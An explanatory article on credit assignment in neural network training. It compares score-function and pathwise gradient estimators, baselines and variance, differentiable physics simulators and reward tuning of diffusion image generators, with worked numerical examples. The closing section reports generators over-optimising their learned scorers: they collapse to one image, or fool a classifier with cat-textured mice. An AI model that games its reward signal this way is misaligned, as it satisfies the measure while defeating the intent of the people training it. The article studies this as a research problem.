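# Credit Assignment and Reward Variance in Reinforcement Learning and in Differentiable Training

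## How a training signal reaches a model's parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training searches for parameter values that make the function useful. Nearly all training methods run the network, measure how well it did, shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the measurement, and repeat. In supervised learning, the measurement compares the network's output with an example of the right output. In reinforcement learning, the network tries something and some kind of grader scores the attempt. Developers train today's language models both ways, first on enormous amounts of text and later on scores for the model's own answers.

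Credit assignment is the problem of determining which parts of a network, or which of its choices, were responsible for a good or bad result. When only smooth functions connect the parameters to the measurement, calculus solves this problem exactly. If the route instead passes through a random choice and returns only a score, training has to rely on statistics, making many attempts and using averages to estimate which choices led to good scores. Averages over a few attempts vary widely, and this variance strongly affects how fast such training can go.

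### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. Its gradient is a list of derivatives, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its derivative. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, since computing billions of derivatives one at a time would be impractical. It applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the loss, and reuses each layer's result for the layer before it.

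A toy case is enough to show most of what matters here. A model must pick one of ten options, exactly one of which is correct. Its last layer produces ten numbers z(1) to z(10), the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(10))]

Before training, all ten logits are equal and every option has probability 0.1.

Suppose the trainer has a label, meaning a record of which option is correct. Call that option c. The usual loss is −log p(c), which is large when the model gives the correct option a small probability. To differentiate it, take the logarithm of the softmax, log p(a) = z(a) − log(sum of exponentials), and then the derivative with respect to each logit z(j):

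derivative of log p(a) with respect to z(j) = 1 − p(j) if j = a, and −p(j) otherwise

An exercise sheet from the University of Mannheim has students prove this identity, and every figure in the ten-option example follows from it. With the label, the gradient of the loss is −0.9 on the correct logit and +0.1 on each of the nine others. Its squared length is 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90. Nothing in this calculation is random, so the gradient has no sampling noise. The choice of the next question may well be random, but that is equally true of reinforcement learning. One step of size 1 against this gradient raises the correct option's probability from 10% to about 23%.

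Backpropagation then uses these ten numbers to compute a derivative for every weight in the network. For a last-layer weight connecting a hidden unit to a logit, the derivative is the number at that logit multiplied by the hidden unit's activity, so a weight from a hidden unit with zero activity does not change. Backpropagation applies the same rule to earlier layers, and each weight's derivative reflects its actual effect on the ten outputs.

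### Policy, reward and the missing derivative

Now take the label away. In reinforcement learning the model acts as a policy, a probability distribution over actions given a situation. It draws an action at random from that distribution, and the grader returns a reward, here 1 for the correct option and 0 for any other. One complete attempt is a rollout. For a language model the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words) and a rollout is a whole answer. The aim is to make the expected reward as large as possible:

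E[r] = p(1) r(1) + … + p(10) r(10)

With rewards of 1 and 0 this is simply the probability of the correct option.

The reward is a number, usually with no derivative available, because the grader may be a person or a program that runs tests. Even a differentiable grader would not help directly in the toy case, because the model's choice jumps from one option to another with no values in between, so the chain rule cannot be applied from the reward back to the logits.

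The logits depend on the weights through smooth layers, so reinforcement learning of a neural network can backpropagate through those layers just as supervised learning does, but it lacks the derivative of the reward. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) gives a method for networks in which only the output units are random. The method computes the derivative of the log-probability of the sampled output, injects it at the output units, and runs the standard backward pass from there.

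Reinforcement learning does not require backpropagation, and the first networks Williams analysed did not use it. Every unit in them behaves randomly, receives the same single-number reward, and adjusts itself according to the correlation between its own fluctuations and that reward. Williams pointed out that this scheme ignores everything the designer knows about how the units connect. Training a modern language model uses that knowledge, because only the choice of tokens is random and the rest of the computation is differentiable.

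### Credit across time and credit across parameters

"Credit assignment" can refer to two problems, and writers often use it for one without mentioning the other. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey, uses the example of a chess game. Credit assignment can mean working out which moves contributed most to the win or loss, or which parameters to change. The survey argues that the second sense is more useful for learning, since learning happens by changing connections.

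Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* uses the usual names for the two problems. Temporal credit assignment distributes credit for an outcome over the sequence of actions that may have contributed to it. Structural credit assignment distributes credit for an action over the internal components that may have produced it. The two problems can be studied separately, and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), covers only the temporal one. They define it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome, and they stress the difficulty of telling lucky outcomes apart from those caused by good decisions.

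Backpropagation solves the structural problem by computing exactly how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of each action. It does not solve the temporal problem if the only feedback is a score at the end. Williams extended the 1992 method to episodes of many steps by adding up the log-probability derivatives from every step and multiplying the sum by the final reward. The result is correct on average, but Williams reported that the method learned especially slowly because it spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past steps. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), both Williams's method and GRPO, a widely used successor that compares several answers to the same question, give every token in a language model's answer the same signal.

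When every step is differentiable, the temporal and spatial credit assignment problems merge. A network that runs for a hundred steps is equivalent to a network a hundred times as deep that reuses its weights, so backpropagation can treat the steps as layers. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of biological learning, describes backpropagation through time as a way of reducing the temporal problem to the spatial one. This requires derivatives at every step, including steps outside the network, in the world or in the grader. Where those derivatives are missing, credit across time has to be assigned by comparing outcomes.

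### The score-function gradient

How can a model climb the expected reward without the reward's derivative? Write θ for the parameters and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them. The reward for a given action is a fixed number, so only the probabilities change with θ:

∇E[r] = Σ r(a) ∇p(a)

This is correct but of little use for anything larger than a toy. It is a sum over every possible action, and a language model has more possible answers than anyone could list. The way out is a fact about logarithms: ∇log p(a) = ∇p(a) / p(a), hence ∇p(a) = p(a) ∇log p(a). Substituting gives

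∇E[r] = Σ p(a) r(a) ∇log p(a) = E[ r(a) ∇log p(a) ]

The sum is now an average over actions drawn from the policy, so sampling can estimate it. We draw an action, observe the reward, and multiply it by the gradient of that action's log-probability. Even a single draw gives an unbiased estimate. Statisticians call ∇log p the score function, so this is known as the score-function estimator.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was working on stable nuclear reactor design. Williams brought it to neural networks under the name REINFORCE, an acronym for the update rule, which changes each weight by a learning rate times the reward (minus an offset) times the derivative of the log-probability. Williams proved that the average update never points away from higher expected reward,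 and that it is proportional to the true gradient when all weights share one learning rate.

The derivation requires that the probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters and that the samples come from the current policy. The reward must depend on the parameters only through the action; otherwise the gradient gains an extra term. For continuous actions, swapping the derivative with an integral requires some technical conditions, which Mohamed and colleagues think machine learning problems usually meet. The derivation assumes almost nothing about the reward function itself, which can be discontinuous and have an unknown formula.

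The score-function formula requires that the set of possible outcomes not depend on the parameters. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate this with a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. The average of x is θ/2, so its derivative is +1/2, but the formula gives −1/2. Raising θ lowers the probability density within the old range and adds new possible values above it, and the formula accounts only for the first effect. A softmax meets the requirement because it gives every option some probability whatever the logits are.

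In the ten-option example, the correct option gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. If the model draws the correct option, the gradient estimate is +0.9 on the correct logit and −0.1 on each of the others, which is the same step the label would have produced. If the model draws a wrong option, the reward is zero and so is the estimate. The model draws the correct option one time in ten, so the average gradient is +0.09 on the correct logit and −0.01 on each of the others, with a squared length of 0.0081 + 9 × 0.0001 = 0.009.

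The squared length of the expected reward gradient is 0.009, a hundredth of the label gradient's 0.90. This difference comes from the objectives, not from sampling. The label's objective is log p(c), and the reward's is p(c). The gradient of log p(c) is the gradient of p(c) divided by p(c), which is 0.1 here. It therefore points in the same direction but is ten times as long, so its squared length is a hundred times as large. Multiplying the reward by ten would make the lengths equal, but it would also multiply the noise by ten.

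The variance of a random vector is its average squared length minus the squared length of its average. Whichever option the model draws, the vector ∇log p has squared length 0.90. With rewards of 1 and 0, the estimate has squared length 0.90 one time in ten and zero otherwise, so its average squared length is 0.09. The estimate's average is the true gradient, which has squared length 0.009, so the variance is 0.081, nine times the gradient's squared length. Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, so with nine draws the variance equals the gradient's squared length.

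### Why subtracting a baseline is free

The offset in Williams's rule is a baseline, a number b that the trainer subtracts from the reward before multiplying. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient alone, for a simple reason. The term it adds to the average is

E[ b ∇log p(a) ] = b Σ p(a) ∇p(a)/p(a) = b Σ ∇p(a) = b ∇(Σ p(a)) = b ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof pulls the baseline b outside the sum, which is valid only if b does not depend on the sampled action. It can therefore depend on the question or on earlier rewards, but not on the reward of the present attempt. If b equaled that reward, every update would be zero.

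In the example, setting b to the average reward, 0.1, gives a draw of the correct option a weight of 0.9 and a draw of a wrong option a weight of −0.1, where before it had none. Wrong draws now provide some information, but not much, because each one lowers the logit of the option drawn and slightly raises the other nine, eight of which are also wrong. The gradient estimate for the correct logit still averages 0.09, with 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 from correct draws and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 from wrong ones. The average squared length of the estimate falls to 0.90 × (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.081, and subtracting the squared length of the average gradient, 0.009, leaves a variance of 0.072.

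The baseline reduces the variance by only one ninth here, but it saves far more when a large constant is added to every reward. If the grader gives 11 for the correct option and 10 for the others, the task is the same, and so is the average gradient, since the extra 10 acts like a baseline of −10. But the average squared reward is now 0.1 × 121 + 0.9 × 100 = 102.1, so the average squared length of the estimate is 0.90 × 102.1 = 91.89, and the variance is about 91.9. It would take an average over more than 10,000 draws to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. With a baseline of 10.1, the new average reward, the weights return to 0.9 and −0.1 and the variance to 0.072.

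Without a baseline, every option the model draws in that case gets a strong push upwards, because every reward is large and positive. With a step size of 1, which is unreasonably large here, a single wrong draw raises its own logit by 9 and lowers each of the others by 1. The model would then pick that wrong option more than 99.9% of the time, receiving a reward of 10 each time. The average update over all possible draws still favours the correct option, but no particular run follows that average. With a baseline between 10 and 11, each draw raises the correct option's logit, whether the draw was right or wrong.

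Williams described the same effect in a unit with two possible outputs. If rewards are always positive and the baseline is zero, learning resembles a biased random walk with some chance of settling permanently on the worse output. If the baseline is between the two rewards, every step goes towards the better output. In practice, the baseline is usually a running average of recent rewards. Course notes from McGill University (2023) describe a test with ten options in which the experimenters raised all the expected rewards by 4. This made no difference with a running-average baseline, because the baseline adapted to the new level at once.

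The baseline that minimises the variance is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared length of its ∇log p, so the plain average is not always the best choice. This result is an exercise on another University of Mannheim sheet. In the ten-option case all those lengths are equal, so the plain average is the best baseline and no constant gives a variance below 0.072. The optimal formula may also bring little gain in other cases. Williams cited simulations in which it improved speed only slightly over the mean.

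### Gradient variance and reward variance

The word "variance" has so far meant the scatter of the gradient estimate. The reward also has a variance, the spread of scores among the answers the policy is likely to give, and the two are easy to confuse because a good trainer wants one of them low and the other not too low. Write m for the average reward and V for the variance of the reward. For the ten equally likely options,

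gradient variance = 0.90 × [V + (m − b)²] − 0.009

With rewards of 1 and 0, V is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With rewards of 11 and 10, V is also 0.09, because adding a constant to every reward does not change their spread. The entire difference between 0.081 and 91.9 comes from (m − b)², the squared distance between the average reward and the baseline, which carries no information about which option is better. A baseline equal to the average reward removes this term, but no constant baseline can remove V.

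Eliminating V would not be desirable either. If the grader gives 10 to every option, V is zero, and the average gradient is also zero because no option is better than any other. Without a baseline, however, the gradient estimate still has a variance of 0.90 × 100 = 90, so individual updates would move the parameters erratically even though the rewards favor no option.

| Signal | Baseline | Reward variance | Squared length of average gradient | Gradient variance |
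|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | – | – | 0.90 | 0 |
| Reward 1 or 0 | none | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| Reward 1 or 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.072 |
| Reward 11 or 10 | none | 0.09 | 0.009 | 91.9 |
| Reward 11 or 10 | 10.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.072 |
| Reward 10 for every option | none | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Reward 10 for every option | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mohamed and colleagues show that the score-function gradient for any parameter equals the covariance between the reward and that parameter's score, because the score averages to zero. The square of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two variances, so a small reward variance limits the gradient, however good the grader is in other respects. This is why learning stalls when success is very rare or when all likely answers score alike. In the example, the gradient reaches this limit. The correct logit has a gradient of 0.09, and its square,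 0.0081, equals the product of the two variances, which are 0.09 each.

Reward variance is necessary but not sufficient for learning. Differences in reward must also correspond to differences in what the policy did. Doubling all rewards quadruples V, but it also quadruples both the squared gradient and the variance of the gradient estimate, so it only increases the effective step size.

Giving every action the same credit adds noise from actions that did not affect the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues use a small example in which an agent makes several choices, but only the first determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0. In a version with two choices, each between two equally likely options, both are credited with the final reward. The second choice has no influence on the reward, so its average gradient is correctly zero, but its gradient variance is 0.25, compared with 0.125 for the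 first. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward lowers the variance to zero for the first choice and 0.125 for the second, so all the remaining noise comes from the irrelevant action. Each further irrelevant action that shares the reward adds more noise, which is one reason gradient variance tends to grow with the length of an answer.

### The pathwise gradient

If the reward does have a derivative, there is another way to proceed. Many random quantities are fixed noise put through a smooth function. A draw x from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, for instance, is x = μ + σε, where ε is a standard normal draw that knows nothing of μ or σ. In general, write x = g(ε, θ). The expected reward is then an average over ε, whose distribution does not contain the parameters, and the gradient can move inside the average:

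∇E[r(x)] = ∇E[ r(g(ε, θ)) ] = E[ r′(x) ∇g(ε, θ) ]

Here r′(x) is the slope of the reward at the sampled outcome, and ∇g is the effect of the parameters on that outcome. For the normal distribution, x changes by one for each unit of μ and by ε for each unit of σ. Practitioners call this estimate the pathwise gradient or the reparameterisation trick. Williams's 1992 paper already describes it as a way of backpropagating through a random number generator.

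The pathwise gradient has more requirements than the score-function gradient. It requires writing the sampling as a differentiable function of the parameters and an independent source of noise, and knowing the derivative of the reward, including the derivative of any step between the action and the reward. The reward must also vary continuously with the parameters when the noise is held fixed.

The ten options fail that last condition. A program can sample one of them with fixed noise by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and returning the first option if the number falls in the first tenth, the second if it falls in the next, and so on. Changing a logit slightly moves the boundaries between the tenths, but almost every draw still returns the same option with the same reward, so the derivative along the path is zero. Averaging these derivatives therefore gives zero, even though the true gradient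 is not zero. A reward that is 1 when a continuous quantity is above a threshold and 0 when it is below fails in the same way.

The pathwise estimate has extra requirements, but its variance is usually much lower. One test case in Mohamed and colleagues is the average of (x − k)² for a normal x with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. When k = 0, the true derivative with respect to the mean is 2. The pathwise estimate from one draw is 2x, with a variance of 4. The score-function estimate is x²(x − 1), with a variance of 30. Subtracting the average outcome as a baseline reduces that to 18, still four and a half times the pathwise variance. A single pathwise draw includes the slope, which gives the direction in which the outcome would rise, while a score-function draw includes only the outcome's value at one point, so the slope has to be estimated by comparing many draws.

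This advantage is common but not guaranteed. The square of the outcome function's steepest slope bounds the pathwise variance, so the variance is small when the function slopes gently, however many parameters there are. A jagged function has steep slopes, which make the bound large, and Mohamed and colleagues show cases where the pathwise estimate is the noisier of the two. As σ shrinks to zero, the pathwise gradient becomes the ordinary derivative, but the score-function gradient has no such limit because a policy that always takes the same action provides no alternatives to compare.

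### Both gradients in one network

Real systems mix smooth computation with random choices. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives a single method for estimating gradients in all such systems. The method represents a system as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each node is an input (such as a parameter), a deterministic function of earlier nodes, or a random draw whose distribution depends on earlier nodes. Some of the deterministic nodes are costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

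The gradient of the expected total cost has two parts. Each random node that a parameter reaches through differentiable functions contributes a score-function term, which is the gradient of the sampled value's log-probability, multiplied by the sum of the costs downstream of that node. Each cost that a parameter reaches through differentiable functions alone contributes an ordinary chain-rule term. The chain rule stops at a random node, so the functions downstream of it need not be differentiable or even known. Schulman and colleagues point out that this is why policy gradients still work when the reward function is discontinuous.

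Crediting each choice only with the rewards downstream of it does some temporal credit assignment without losing accuracy. If a system makes two random choices and receives a reward after each, the first choice gets credit for both rewards and the second only for the later one. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, because that reward is downstream of every choice.

The recipe also shows how little the computer code for the two kinds of training differs. Schulman and colleagues construct a surrogate loss, an ordinary differentiable function whose gradient equals the estimate, so that standard software can backpropagate through it. For the ten options, with the sign arranged for climbing, it is

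(r − b) × log p(a)

where a is the option drawn and the software treats r − b, the advantage, as a constant. Supervised learning climbs log p(c). So a reinforcement update is a supervised update with the model's own choice in the place of the label and the advantage as its weight, negative if the choice did worse than the baseline. When the model happens to draw the correct option, with reward 1 and no baseline, the two updates are identical.

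In this example, the two kinds of training therefore differ only in which option appears inside the logarithm and what number multiplies it. An obvious way to try to improve training is to estimate that number better. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) extended baselines and critics to arbitrary graphs. A critic is a learned prediction of the costs still to come. It can replace the costs that actually followed a choice, which keeps the randomness of later draws out of the estimate, though the critic's own errors may affect it.

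## Simulators and image generators, where both kinds of gradient are available

A language model picks discrete tokens, so a trainer cannot differentiate a reward through its choices. Physics simulators and image generators work with continuous numbers, and their designers can make every step from the parameters to the reward differentiable. A trainer can then estimate the gradient of the same objective with either the pathwise or the score-function formula and compare the two directly. The pathwise gradient often has lower variance in these systems, but differentiability does not guarantee it.

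### Long chains of derivatives

A physics simulator takes the positions and velocities of, say, a robot's parts, along with the forces from its motors, and computes the positions and velocities a fraction of a second later. A differentiable simulator also supplies the derivative of each new state with respect to the old state and the forces. Backpropagation can then run from the reward through the whole episode to the policy. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo and NVIDIA's Newton among current differentiable simulators.

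Differentiating through a simulator can work very well. *StableTracker* (2025) compares this pathwise method with two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic, on the task of following a moving target. All three used the same network and closely matched settings. The pathwise method learned faster and reached higher rewards. It builds on short-horizon actor-critic, which differentiates through only a short stretch of each episode and uses a learned prediction of the rewards after that.

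Short stretches help because of how the chain rule works over time. Write s(t) for the state at step t and suppose that each step computes s(t+1) = f(s(t), θ). The effect of the first state on the last is a product with one factor per step:

ds(T)/ds(0) = ds(T)/ds(T−1) × … × ds(2)/ds(1) × ds(1)/ds(0)

If the state is a single number and every factor is 1.1, the product is about 14,000 after 100 steps and about 4 × 10¹⁶ after 400. If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003 after 100 steps, so early actions get almost no credit. In practice, the state consists of many numbers, so each factor is a matrix, called a Jacobian. Its eigenvalues, the amounts by which it scales vectors in certain directions, take the place of the 1.1 or 0.9.

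Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, measured these eigenvalues on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With a randomly initialised policy, many of them were larger than 1, and the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. When they multiplied the same initial weights by 0.01, the eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the gradient did not explode. So whether the gradient explodes depends on the policy as well as the simulator, and training can move a policy into the unstable range.

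A very large derivative can be correct. In a chaotic system, a tiny change at the start leads to a completely different ending, so the derivative is huge and can point in opposite directions for two slightly different draws of the noise. These values mostly cancel over infinitely many draws, leaving a modest average gradient, but they do not cancel over a few hundred. Metz and colleagues plotted Ant's loss along a line through parameter space and found that the curve was smooth for short episodes and jagged for longer ones. Averaging over random seeds smoothed the curve, but the variance of the pathwise gradient still grew exponentially with episode length.

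They also illustrate this in one dimension with the function 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1, adding normal noise to x. Raising w makes the waves steeper without making them taller. The variance of the pathwise gradient grew with w, while that of the score-function gradient stayed constant.

In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it, using 1,000 trajectories simulated with a learned model of the dynamics. The pathwise gradient behaved well at one setting of the policy's parameters, but at another setting a short distance away its variance was about 400,000 times as large. They estimated that an accurate gradient there would take some 400 million trajectories, and that training would amount to a random walk. Score-function estimates remained usable at both settings. Earlier researchers had blamed local minima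 for the failure of pathwise gradients, but Parmas and colleagues found that the main cause was variance, which they called the "curse of chaos".

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that if the total cost of an episode is bounded, the variance of score-function gradients is at most proportional to the number of steps times the number of action dimensions. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) describes this growth in variance as the tradeoff for not needing derivatives of the physics. The bound does not contain those derivatives, so steep or chaotic dynamics cannot increase it. In a test with a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, Suh and colleagues found that the pathwise gradient became noisier than the score-function gradient as the episode grew longer.

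This reversal can also happen without chaos. In another of their tests, one block pushes a second towards a goal, and a spring models the contact between them. The pathwise gradient trained faster with a soft spring, but the score-function gradient did better with a spring 100 times as stiff, where small changes in position caused large changes in force.

The obvious remedy is to truncate backpropagation. Metz and colleagues trained Ant over 400 steps and found no useful policy by backpropagating through all of them, despite an extensive search over settings. Capping the size of the gradient did not help. They then stopped the backward pass at regular intervals. The robot learned to lunge a small distance and stay on its feet with short intervals, learned nothing with long ones, and walked only within a narrow range of intermediate lengths. Truncation reduces variance by ignoring an action's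 effect on rewards beyond the cut, so it also discards correct credit for distant consequences. PPO, which never differentiates through the simulator, easily outperformed all of these runs.

### Collisions and step functions

Steep derivatives make the pathwise gradient noisy, but a jump in the outcome can make it wrong no matter how many samples the trainer averages. Collisions produce such jumps. For example, a tiny change in aim can decide whether a thrown ball clears a wall or hits it.

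The simplest case is a step function, which Suh and colleagues use as their first counterexample. The policy's aim is θ, the noise ε is normal with standard deviation 1, and the reward is 1 if θ + ε is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0 the expected reward is 0.5, and it rises with θ at a rate of 1/√(2π), about 0.40. As with the ten options, the reward is flat around almost every draw, so every pathwise estimate is 0, which gives the estimates no variance but an error of about 0.40.

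The score-function estimate for the same problem is (r − b) × ε, because ε is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ. Without a baseline, a draw with positive ε contributes ε and a draw with negative ε contributes nothing. The average is 0.40, the correct value, and the variance is 0.34. With a baseline of 0.5, a positive draw contributes 0.5ε and a negative draw contributes −0.5ε, which is also positive. Every draw then moves the aim in the right direction, and the variance falls to 0.09.

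Simulator designers often replace a jump with a steep ramp, for instance in models of friction. This makes the pathwise gradient correct on average but hardly more useful. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, its slope is 1,000, and about one draw in 2,500 lands on it. That draw gives an estimate of 1,000 and the rest give 0, so the average is again 0.40, but the variance is about 400. A batch of 100 draws misses the ramp 96% of the time, and every estimate in it is then 0. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". The estimator is unbiased in theory, but a finite batch looks both precise and biased.

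The error can change where training ends as well as how long it takes. In one task, which was to throw a ball past a wall, training with the pathwise gradient stalled in a flat region, while training with the score-function gradient reached the optimum. In a second task, the goal was to hit a pivoting bar with a ball and transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Training with the pathwise gradient kept increasing the transfer until the ball missed the bar, and it could not recover. Training with the score-function gradient converged to a safer throw, because some of the noisy samples had already missed the bar and scored badly.

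### Mixing the two gradients

A trainer with both estimates can take a weighted average of them, α times the pathwise gradient plus (1 − α) times the score-function gradient. If their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the variance is

α = V(score) / [V(score) + V(path)]

where V is the variance of each estimate. If the pathwise variance is 1 and the score-function variance is 9, then α is 0.9 and the mixture has a variance of 0.9, slightly lower than either alone.

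Parmas and colleagues recompute the weights at every time step of the backward pass, so their algorithm can use derivatives over short stretches even when the derivative through the whole episode is useless. In one version of the cart-and-pole task with moderate noise, training succeeded 74% of the time with pathwise gradients, 96% with score-function gradients and 99% with the mixture. On balancing a unicycle, the rates were 80%, 47% and 94%. Under very heavy noise, the score-function gradient alone did slightly better than the mixture.

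Weighting by variance can fail at jumps because the trainer estimates the variances from the same samples. In the ramp example, a batch of pathwise estimates that are all zero has no measured variance, so the formula gives the pathwise estimate all the weight. Suh and colleagues added a safeguard that lowers α when the two estimates disagree by more than a set tolerance. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) repeated those experiments and found that the tolerance had to be tuned separately for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million.

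Their own test compares the scatter of the rewards with the scatter of the derivatives. In the ramp example, about half of a batch scores 1 and half scores 0 while all the derivatives are zero, which no gently curving function could produce. The test detects this combination and switches to the score-function gradient. A single setting worked on all the tasks from the earlier paper.

Onoda and colleagues asked whether bias at jumps is the main obstacle in ordinary robot control. They used three standard simulated tasks and made the contacts in two of them much stiffer than usual. On CartPole, a cart with a pole, the score-function gradient did worse than the other methods, which performed about equally well. On Ant, neither pure gradient did well. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the score-function gradient did better than the pathwise one. Weighting the two gradients by variance at each time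 step gave the best results on Ant and Hopper, without any check for jumps. The bias that Suh and colleagues identified did reappear in tasks built around a jump, but variance was the larger problem on these benchmarks.

### Tuning an image generator to a learned score

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of perhaps 50 steps to produce an image. After training the model on captioned images, developers often tune it to produce images that score higher. One common scorer is a neural network trained on 176,000 human ratings to predict, on a scale from 1 to 10, how attractive people will find an image. Its output therefore has a derivative with respect to every pixel.

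The first way to use such a scorer ignores that derivative. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action. The network computes the mean of a normal distribution, and the next, slightly cleaner image is drawn from that distribution, so the log-probability of each step is easy to calculate. The paper's method, DDPO, then applies Williams's rule for episodes of many steps, which gives every denoising step equal credit for the final score.

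DDPO needs only a number from the scorer, so Black and colleagues could reward small file sizes, or the match between a prompt and another model's description of the image. They also ran into missing reward variance. The original model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have taught it nothing. The model improved on that prompt only because it carried over what it learned from easier ones.

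Two other methods from 2023, DRaFT and AlignProp, differentiate through the scorer and back through the denoising steps. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduces AlignProp. Backpropagation takes a lot of memory here because it needs the intermediate results of all 50 steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues put the requirement at about a terabyte. They reduced it to 15 gigabytes by training only small added matrices, called low-rank adapters, and by recomputing most intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them.

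The pathwise methods were much more efficient than DDPO. Clark and colleagues report raising the attractiveness score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. Prabhudesai and colleagues report needing a twenty-fifth of DDPO's data. On HPSv2, a scorer trained on people's choices between pairs of images, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach a level that took DDPO about 23 hours on the same hardware. For animals absent from the training prompts, AlignProp's final attractiveness score was 8.71, compared with 6.82 for DDPO. Developers of the pathwise methods ran these comparisons themselves, and they used versions of Stable Diffusion that are now old, so the rough size of the gains matters more than the exact ratios.

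The long chain causes trouble here too. Clark and colleagues varied how many of the final denoising steps the backward pass went through:

| Steps differentiated | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Original model, no tuning | 0.270 |
| 50 (all) | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |
| 1, averaged over extra noise draws | 0.354 |

The gradient grew rapidly with the number of steps included, and capping its size closed only part of the gap. A single step can be enough because the network uses the same weights at every step, so training on the last step also changes the others. Prabhudesai and colleagues found one step too few, and got their best results by choosing the number at random between 0 and 50 for each update. The two groups disagree about how many steps to differentiate through, but neither recommends always using all of them.

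Newer image generators mostly use flow matching, in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise towards an image. They too can be trained with either kind of gradient. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) describes policy-gradient methods and direct reward backpropagation as separate families, and reports improvements in reward backpropagation on three recent models. The best-known policy-gradient method for flow matching is Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to images. As *CANDOR* (2026) explains, Flow-GRPO takes each image's reward, subtracts a baseline equal to the mean reward of the images generated for the same prompt, and divides the difference by the spread of rewards across the whole batch.

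The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) concludes that differentiable methods are clearly faster and often end with better results. If the reward has no derivative, developers can train a differentiable network to approximate it. The model is then trained to increase that network's estimate of the reward, even where the estimate is wrong.

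### Over-optimising the scorer

Every score in these comparisons comes from the network used as the training reward, or from a similar one. A method that raises the score faster also reaches the scorer's mistakes faster. With DRaFT, images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture, even when Clark and colleagues randomly disabled up to 95% of the scorer's units during training. When Prabhudesai and colleagues differentiated through all 50 steps, the model collapsed within two passes through the training prompts and then produced the same image for every prompt. Varying the number of steps they differentiated through prevented this, but they still list over-optimisation of an imperfect scorer as a limitation.

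In one DRaFT experiment, Clark and colleagues rewarded the generator when a standard image classifier labelled its pictures of mice as cats. The generator mostly kept the shape of a mouse and gave it cat-like textures, because the classifier relied heavily on texture. Training could exploit this weakness directly by using the classifier's derivative, whereas a score-function method would have had to produce some cat-textured mice by chance before it could reinforce them.

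Withholding the derivative slows this process but does not prevent it. Black and colleagues chose not to study over-optimisation, but rewarding agreement with the prompt had the unintended effect of making nearly all their images more cartoon-like. They suggest that the describing model may recognise simple cartoons more easily. Hiding the scorer's internals therefore gives an overseer more time, and perhaps some chance of noticing odd samples before they dominate, but a policy can still exploit the scorer's errors if it happens to sample outputs that trigger them.

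To keep a model from exploiting flaws in its scorer, researchers usually settle for less than the highest score. Clark and colleagues tuned a model on HPSv2 and checked it with PickScore, a second scorer trained on human preferences. They compared stopping early, penalising distance from the original model, and shrinking the learned adapters after training, and found that shrinking worked best. A second scorer can catch gains that appear only on the first, but two networks trained on similar judgements may share mistakes.

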